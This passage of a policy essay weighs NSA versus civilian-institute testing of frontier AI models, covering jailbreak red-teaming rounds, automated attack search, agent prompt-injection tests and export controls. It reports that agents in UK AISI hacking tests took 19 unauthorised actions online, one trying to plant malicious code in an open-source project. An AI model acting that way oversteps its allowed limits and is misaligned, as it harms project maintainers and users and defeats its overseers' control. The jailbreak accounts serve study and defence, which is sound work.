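Finally, a rival model of similar ability would end the advantage, whether or not the American one was public. Stanislav Fort, whose company sells AI security tools, argues that this has partly happened. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos's analysis when his team tested them on the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, his team already knew where to look, and searching a large program without that knowledge is much harder. CAISI's eight-month estimate suggests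 a real but limited lead.

The head start is therefore most useful for software that a few companies maintain and can update automatically, such as web browsers. It helps less with hospital equipment or industrial machinery that the owner can't easily take out of service. Thirty days is also very short compared with Anthropic's experience, so the benefit depends heavily on how long developers let the trusted partners work before release. None of this requires a spy agency to do the testing, as Anthropic set up Project Glasswing before the order existed. But the NSA could add knowledge of which flaws foreign spies are looking for or already using, so that defenders fix those first.

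### An agency that also breaks in

The main objection is that the NSA has a use for unfixed flaws. Suppose a model under test finds an unknown flaw in a router used by both American hospitals and a Chinese ministry. An organisation that only tested models would tell the manufacturer. The NSA could instead use the flaw to spy on the ministry, but only while it remains unfixed, which also leaves the hospitals exposed.

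The agency might want to protect a model's abilities in the same way. If a model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into phones, a tester would tell the developer, who might train it to refuse such requests, but the NSA might prefer to keep the finding to itself and use the model. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office interprets the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If that is right, the decision would belong to an official with a reason to withhold some results.

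The NSA is already using these models for both purposes. According to a New York Times report cited by DiMolfetta, officials are evaluating how well Mythos identifies weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and are also testing American defences with it. Imbordino's cybersecurity directorate at the NSA handles both intelligence collection and defence.

Keeping flaws secret has backfired before. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the NSA hoarded flaws in Microsoft software, and that these leaked online and were used in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Many of the victims were in countries friendly to the United States.

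### The equities process

The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose software flaws. The "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies in a flaw. According to EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the government can tell the developer about a flaw or withhold it for intelligence, law enforcement or offensive hacking. Since 2014, the government's stated policy has been to disclose by default.

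In November 2017, the first Trump administration published the rules for deciding whether to disclose security flaws the government finds. Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* describes a board drawn from many agencies that weighs the benefit of fixing a flaw against the value of keeping it secret. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government* suggests that the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments might favour disclosure, while the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are more likely to favour secrecy. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider after a year.

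Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the public text of NSPM-11 mentions this process. The process probably covers a flaw that NSA staff find by running a model on government computers, because EPIC describes it as applying to flaws that the government has "obtained or discovered", and an official who finds a flaw with an AI model has discovered it.

Other cases are less clear. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the company may be able to see the flaw in its logs and report it to the manufacturer before any board meets. The 2017 rules also make exceptions where a partner agreement restricts what the government may disclose. The order provides for nondisclosure terms to protect developers, and broad terms could bring flaws found during a test within that exception. Outsiders can't check whether the terms are that broad without seeing the framework.

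The process also would not require the NSA to tell a developer that its model hacks phones well, because it concerns flaws in technology, not knowledge of what a model can do. A method of getting around the model's refusals is a harder case. It resembles a software flaw because the developer could fix it once told, but an agency could argue that it is a way of using the product.

The number of flaws may cause more trouble than the definitions. In 2016, Columbia University researcher Jason Healey estimated from interviews and public documents that the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws (Fortune, 2016). A board can discuss dozens of cases one at a time, but a single model can now produce hundreds of serious findings. In April, Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command (or of the NSA, according to the digest *IC Technology & Surveillance*, 2026), warned of a coming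 debate over whether the government should disclose such flaws or keep them for offensive use.

### The agencies' reply

Defenders of the agencies say the agencies already disclose flaws they could have used. In 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a severe flaw in Windows instead of exploiting it, and many people praised the agency for shifting towards defence. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* doubts this, and one well-publicised disclosure can't show how many other flaws the agency kept. Healey's estimate of a stockpile of dozens is better evidence for the agencies, since critics had supposed it was far larger. But the estimate is ten years old, and finding a serious flaw took much more skilled work then.

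Officials also point to their rules. When the White House published the equities rules in 2017, its cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, stressed the importance of transparency, according to Tom's Hardware's *How US Government Reveals Security Vulnerabilities*. Kosiba says that people at the NSA will always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. His assurance mainly concerns surveillance law, and withholding a flaw can be legal.

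A stronger reply is that a flaw found by a model nearing release is a poor one to keep secret. Once the public has the model, criminals and foreign spies can use it to find the same flaw, so the NSA's secret may last only weeks. Keeping quiet would then leave American systems open to attack in exchange for very little intelligence. This reasoning is weaker when a developer keeps its model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A flaw might then stay secret until a rival model catches up, which by CAISI's estimate could give the NSA about eight months to use it.

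## The case for testing by civilian institutes

Unlike the NSA, CAISI and UK AISI do not break into foreign networks, so their staff gain nothing by hiding a flaw from the company that could fix it. The case for these institutes starts with that difference and also rests on their skills, the range of dangers they test for, and methods that other researchers can check.

A civilian institute's distance from spying may also help it get access to models, since companies share them voluntarily. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, argues that a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later regulate it. LawAI was writing about regulators, but a company could be just as wary of an agency that wants the model for its own operations.

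### Skills, remit and open methods

Getting past a model's safeguards takes different skills from breaking into a network. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by Britain's AISI, describes the institute's specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail. CAISI has automated part of this work. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, CAISI's system uses an evolutionary search, which generally means trying many attacks, keeping those that come closest to working, altering them and trying again. The effort needed to find a successful attack shows how well protected the model is. A fixed list of attacks often makes a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt.

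The institutes also test for risks other than hacking. CAISI tests what models can do in chemistry and biology, and UK AISI also studies loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. CAISI's agreements let it test a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the model is too weak at hacking to count as covered under Executive Order 14409. Microsoft's agreement includes testing systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours", the company said in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

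Outsiders can check some of the testing that civilian institutes do. For example, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite, filled with thousands of realistic files generated by language models, to test whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. It published its early experiments in January 2025 and released improved test code, so other researchers can run the tests on a public model and look for mistakes. CAISI has also asked the public to comment on its draft guidelines for making AI evaluations reproducible, whereas the NSA can't seek public comment on a classified benchmark.

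UK AISI was still publishing findings in October 2026. In one experiment, it tested whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. It found that this worked, but that someone who downloaded the model might be able to undo the effect with further training. CAISI has been less open since June, when White House officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

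Openness also makes it easier to work with outsiders. CAISI has agreements with partners that give it access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. These partners include the testing organisation METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. More than 290 organisations belong to CAISI's consortium.

### The company agreements

In August 2024, the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda provided for access to models and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

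The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, NIST said that the earlier ones now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither statement identified the terms that had changed. But the stated purpose had changed. In 2024 NIST wrote of "safe and trustworthy AI innovation", while in 2026 it put national security first and said the agreements would also help the government understand international competition in AI.

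The March slides give the clearest public outline of the memoranda. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release and shares its results with the developer in confidence so the developer can improve its safeguards. Companies also waive their terms of service. Without a waiver, a tester who kept trying to get a model to break its rules could lose the account. The waiver matters most for tests of the public version, since companies often supply a version with reduced safeguards for measuring abilities.

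Testing after release is valuable because developers keep changing their safeguards and connecting models to new tools. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user, but did its security testing on the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. A review that ended on launch day would have missed these flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of hearing about them.

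### How many evaluations CAISI has published

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of advanced models that were still unreleased. Some reports have wrongly described these completed evaluations as published results. For instance, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits the centre with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations".

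The number published is probably much smaller, although there seems to be no official count. In his June letter to White House officials, Senator Ted Budd cited two, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026 (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI needed no confidential agreement to test them. The memoranda, however, provide for sharing results from unreleased American models in confidence. The figure of 40 is therefore good evidence that CAISI has been busy, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how good the tests were.

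### TRAINS and classified tests

National-security tests require more knowledge than CAISI's staff can have, so the government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, through its AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Homeland Security Department; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

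CAISI chairs the taskforce and is the central point for testing, while the other agencies lend experts and equipment. Together they develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For example, a physicist from an Energy Department laboratory can judge a model's answers about radioactive devices. If the questions are secret, the agreements with companies allow testing in a classified setting.

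Supporters of CAISI see this arrangement as an answer to the complaint that a civilian office lacks secret knowledge. The company deals with one office instead of ten, and the agencies contribute what they know without having to run the whole programme. Budd similarly argued for letting CAISI and the NSA work together. He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise but asked the administration to have CAISI continue testing alongside the agency and publishing as much of its research as possible.

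### A case of repaired safeguards

The best evidence that testing by an institute improves a model's safeguards comes from OpenAI's work with UK AISI. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and a model with some of its guardrails removed. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations, and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts.

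UK AISI then attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again, in rounds that continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining its filters, or correcting how it enforced its rules. By the end, developing a universal method of getting past the protections required sophisticated techniques, and anyone trying would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

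This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its products had become safer. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and the institute welcomed the account when it appeared. But OpenAI gave no before-and-after measurements, so the evidence that repairs took place is stronger than the evidence of how much they helped. The testers also had inside information that criminals would lack, and OpenAI notes that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find some of the weaknesses.

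Anthropic had a similar experience. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters missed, and that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The teams were in contact every day at critical times. Both companies concluded that lasting cooperation can uncover more than a single evaluation. This favours institutes with continuing agreements over a review that gives officials thirty days with a model, although a security agency could build the same sort of relationship.

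### Money and leadership

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, a small fraction of UK AISI's budget. If it carried out all 40 evaluations after signing the first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. Either the staff were very efficient or many of the tests were limited, and readers would need the unpublished reports to tell which.

Money affects whom an institute can hire. According to LawAI, UK AISI has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and better pay than the rest of the civil service. LawAI sees competition with private salaries as a serious problem for any new institute. CAISI can borrow experts through TRAINS, but they have other jobs, and few are likely to specialise in attacking AI safeguards. However, a low budget is a better reason to give CAISI more money than to replace it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and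 support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The loss of directors is harder to excuse. Chris Fall took over in the spring of 2026, after Collin Burns had held the job for four days, and resigned within a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. A testing body can survive for a while without a permanent director if its technical staff stay, but it needs someone senior enough to argue with other agencies and with the companies.

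Some of the people involved have also worked for those companies. Burns came from Anthropic, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later went to work there. Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so a government that refused to hire from them would have few experts to choose from. Still, an official who may later want a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it. Publishing test results would help outsiders see whether that was happening.

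Handling the models safely is another test of an institute's competence. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in its own hacking tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's hacking safeguards. Investigators found no real harm. The incident weakens any claim that institutes are especially careful, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have far more money, disclosed serious failures of the same kind that summer.

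### Independence from the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's reporting line to the White House, new in the autumn of 2026, is informal. Critics fear that politics could affect the centre's decisions and that someone might alter or tone down findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

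A better-funded CAISI might run better tests while having less freedom to report what it found. The informal arrangement makes this risk worse, because Congress and the public cannot easily hold anyone responsible when the lines of authority are unclear. However, CAISI was never as independent as a court. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, and UK AISI is also part of a government department. The institutes have had some distance from intelligence operations and from the daily concerns of the president's staff.

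CAISI has its own conflict of interest, because it is meant to promote the products it tests. Its focus areas in the March slides include spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official with both duties might hesitate to publish a bad result about an American model while its Chinese competitor was gaining customers. The defence of combining them is that customers will trust American models more if somebody has tested them honestly.

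### Access that others can withhold

UK AISI's good relations with companies did not guarantee it access to their models before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before release. Anthropic gave no public reason. Ticong points out that the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, was also restricted to American organisations after a US government review, but UK AISI still got to test it.

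Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report described by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, so if the official was right, the policy made UK AISI wait but did not rule out testing before release. But UK AISI would lose that chance if a company launched a model before the Americans had finished.

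The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The episode still shows that a foreign institute depends on both the company's managers and the officials of the company's own government. CAISI has the advantage of being American, but a company can refuse it too.

This weakness doesn't give the security agencies much of an advantage, because the NSA's review is also voluntary. The NSA may have more influence over companies that want government contracts, and its decision to label a model as covered could affect the model's reputation, but neither gives it a right to receive the model. External auditors are in an even weaker position, because the companies that hire them can limit their access or stop employing them.

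### Where the institutes and the agencies overlap

Civilian institutes differ from security agencies, but their names have become a poor guide to the difference. CAISI and UK AISI both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, yet CAISI continued to test models, and UK AISI still studies loss of control as well as misuse.

Their partners are a better indication of how close the institutes are to the security services. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which spies abroad much as the NSA does. The NSA is a member of CAISI's taskforce, TRAINS. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space", which for the NSA includes hacking.

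A civilian tester may have no reason to hide a flaw, but its findings can still reach agencies that do. The NSA could learn of a model's hacking skills through TRAINS and look for ways to use them. But CAISI would also be working with the developer under an agreement meant to improve the model's safeguards, which makes it harder to withhold findings from the company. This protection is weakest in classified tests, because secrecy rules may prevent CAISI from telling the company how it got a result, or even what the result was.

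Germany's new institute combines the two traditions from the start. The country's National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, partly because Germany had promised at a 2024 international meeting in Seoul to support such bodies. It was operating by early August, having begun as a small group drawn from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. One of these authorities is to handle security and the other safety. The council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but officials have since hinted at a broader remit, and German proposals would have the institute study biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as loss of control.

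LawAI worries more about the hosts' powers than about spying. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the European Union's AI Act, so a company might fear that information it volunteered to the institute would end up in a request for the European Commission to take action against it. LawAI suggests that the institute share only general findings about risk with the two authorities. It also favours making the institute a state-owned company, which could pay its experts more than the civil service does if parliament passed the necessary exemptions. The government has yet to settle the institute's long-term legal form. Most German proposals call for an annual budget of €60 million to €75 million, close to the British level.

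## The case against secret government control over release

Although Executive Order 14409 leaves the release date to the developer, critics fear that companies will come to need permission to release a model. An official who has seen a model early can ask the company to hold it back. The company knows that the same government buys AI, controls exports and can hurt its reputation, so it agrees. After a few such launches, officials expect every company to wait for their approval, though no written rule requires it.

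The left-leaning Center for American Progress takes this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the steps the administration took in 2026 together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Libertarians and AI companies share much of its worry, for different reasons.

### A standard nobody can see

Libertarian critics object first to the secrecy. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, argues that people want outside evaluations because they want a second opinion on a company's claims. If the government hides the criteria and the evaluators, outsiders can't tell whether a favourable decision reflects a good test, political connections or a careless tester. An unfavourable decision raises the same doubts. Londoño accepts that officials must keep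 some details from attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

A more immediate problem for a company is disputing a secret result. Suppose the NSA decides that a model scores just above the threshold, and the developer suspects that the testers gave the model credit for copying a published solution. The developer would need to see the task and the score to challenge the decision. As Koopman of the Abundance Institute observed, the company can't decline the label, and the order provides no appeal.

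Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. A Cato Institute commentary from June argues that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so if hacking ability justified restricting Anthropic's models, it justified restricting other companies' models too. If officials keep their reasons secret, a restricted company and its unrestricted rival can't tell whether their models differed or the officials favored the rival.

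The libertarian argument depends on whether officials can in practice delay a release, because a wrong label does little damage if it has no consequences.

### Power without Congress

The Center for American Progress and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, are less opposed to government control. The Center for American Progress says the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls for keeping enough leverage to slow or halt releases. Both object to the president's officials holding this power without rules from Congress.

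The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse secret control over model releases. Before an election, officials could secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also demand changes to what a model says about politics. The Center offers no evidence that any of this has happened.

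The Brennan Center has more evidence for its account of outside influence. David Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March 2026, but he reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay the order and dropped his opposition only after officials shortened the review period. Some developers also made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the government wanted to punish an uncooperative company. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute shares this concern. In *Trump promised to bring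 order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, he warns against a system in which "politically unfavored actors" suddenly have to withdraw their models.

### Delay and lost customers

Companies mostly worry about time and customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Analysts at RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warned in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

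Foreign customers have a particular reason to hesitate before relying on American models. A Canadian hospital that builds its records system around one could lose access overnight because of a decision in Washington. The law firm HSF Kramer advises businesses to make contingency plans for this, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that foreign buyers may decide not to build on American AI at all. Governments face the same risk. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that in June American officials made Anthropic cut off allied governments, although Trump had just insisted in his national-security memorandum that no vendor should be able to do that to the United States.

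None of these warnings includes a figure for lost sales. If the American lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, a customer who switches to a Chinese supplier may have to accept a weaker product, and a two-week delay uses up only about a twentieth of that lead. A foreign buyer probably cares more about the risk of a sudden cut-off than about a short wait for a new model.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

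On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Government and private testers had already attacked Fable's safeguards. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on this in total without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic notified the government several times before the launch and that the government did not object.

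At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national-security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

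Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every other model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did not stop foreign hackers from getting this particular help. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that the response was out of proportion to the Amazon findings and said that defenders need models to do this kind of work.

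The legal basis was also unclear because the government had not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this with chips bound for China, but it had never used such an order to cut off every foreign national in the world from a product that had been free of export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as extending laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model.

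Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling the company it no longer needed a licence.

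The directive was compulsory, so the government can stop a model without using the voluntary review. It did not use the review here, and the Brennan Center notes that the order's classified testing process could not yet have been running. The episode also does not fit the Center for American Progress' suggestion that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests, because Anthropic had let the government test the model's safeguards before release. Developers might draw the worse lesson that cooperating before release gives them no protection afterwards.

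When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government wider early access to its models, computing power for testing and staff to work with the evaluators. A company whose main product has just been taken off the market is in a poor position to refuse to make such promises. But Anthropic said they partly reflected nearly two years of cooperation, and there is no public evidence that the government made them a condition of ending the controls.

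No one has proved that a government test caused the shutdown, either. Anthropic points to Amazon's research. Cybersecurity News says that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns, which would mean the government's own experts played a larger part, but neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published a test showing a dangerous failure. CAISI reportedly praised the old safeguards, which makes the shutdown harder to explain. However, that report comes from Anthropic, and CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June.

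It is also unclear whether officials had political motives. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to suspect they did, although the administration's allies have denied a connection. Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, which is some evidence that they weren't only trying to punish Anthropic.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to restrict the first release to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch.

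Altman had spoken to Lutnick the day before. According to the same report, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model". A person familiar with the matter said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about twenty companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies. OpenAI says only that it shared the partners' participation with the government. If Axios is right, officials were choosing a private company's first customers for the model.

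The restriction lasted 13 days. On 7 July, a source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

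The official was legally correct. But OpenAI held back its model because officials asked it to, and Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it saw the limited preview as the strongest path to a wide release within weeks, which suggests it thought refusing might delay the release more than agreeing would.

OpenAI may have been afraid of export controls, but this is less certain. The Center for American Progress assumes, surely correctly, that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. But Axios' source says the company was already working with officials on the release before the Anthropic shutdown. OpenAI had also expected that it might need to release the model in stages, and it attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty about what people might do with the model. It had not expected the government to approve individual customers.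 OpenAI agreed, so nobody found out what officials would have done if it had refused.

OpenAI's results lend some support to the government's stated reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated it below the "Critical" level in its safety rules.

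No one has published what the government's testers found. CAISI's work came before the wide release, so a reassuring result may have helped end the restriction. The original request seems to have been a precaution about models this capable, and there is no public sign that GPT-5.6 had failed a particular test. The request also came more than a month before officials finished the August framework, so the case is weak evidence of how they behave now that they have a procedure.

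### The government's answer

The order's ban on licensing, which officials cite, does little to reassure a company that fears export controls, because those controls come from another law.

The danger of hacking gives the government a better argument. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. When officials first hear that researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, they can't know how much the method unlocks. If it unlocked everything Mythos can do, attackers could use it while the agencies were still discussing how to respond.

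That could justify a pause of a few days, but it is harder to see why the pause lasted 18. On the first evening, Anthropic said that other public models could do what Amazon had described. Government testers could have checked this by giving those models the same code. The testers may have had other evidence, but the government has not published any.

The administration can also reply that Trump did not create a new power in June. Congress had already let the Commerce Department control exports, and Commerce could have sent Anthropic the same letter without Executive Order 14409. Repealing the order would therefore leave the power in place. The courts might limit that power, since Congress wrote the law for other purposes. The Cato Institute commentary quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who say that export rules suit single transfers of fixed information between known parties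 but are a poor match for a model that produces endless new output for anonymous users.

Anthropic negotiated rather than asking a judge to decide this question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. The immediate harm ended when the controls were lifted, which may make it harder to get a ruling on whether the government could impose such controls again.

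### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the people who assess models from the officials who make decisions about them. It suggests using federally funded research and development centres for the assessments. These are private or university-run organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

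Under this plan, a centre would examine the evidence and officials with security clearances would make the final decision. The Federation modelled the plan on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. An assessor could notice, for example, that the NSA's testers had given a model too little time on a task or had counted a lucky guess as a success. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and money, and thirty days leaves little time to spare.

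The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would select them and already funds their work. This arrangement could catch technical mistakes, but it would do much less to stop a president who wanted to favour one company, because the officials making the final decision would still answer to him. It also would not have prevented the Fable shutdown, which the Commerce Department ordered under a separate law.

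The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A company that runs a regional power grid might qualify because many people rely on its systems and it has the staff to repair them. A political party would probably fail such a test, which addresses the Center for American Progress' election example. A rejected bank could compare itself with a competitor that officials had accepted. This is the easiest of the reforms to defend because NIST could publish the criteria without revealing any questions from the classified benchmark. However, the criteria would not limit how long officials can delay a model.

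### A law with judicial review

Only Congress can give companies a reliable way to challenge a decision that blocks a model's release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress asks for a temporary version of this power, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

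The FRONTIER Act comes closest in the House. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), the developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and afterwards go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

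This would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, says that a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, so an 18-day shutdown fits within those limits. But Lutnick would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding against Anthropic's comparison with older models. A future Secretary might try to avoid the hearing by claiming that an export order rested on some other danger, so the wording about "the same grounds" would matter a good deal.

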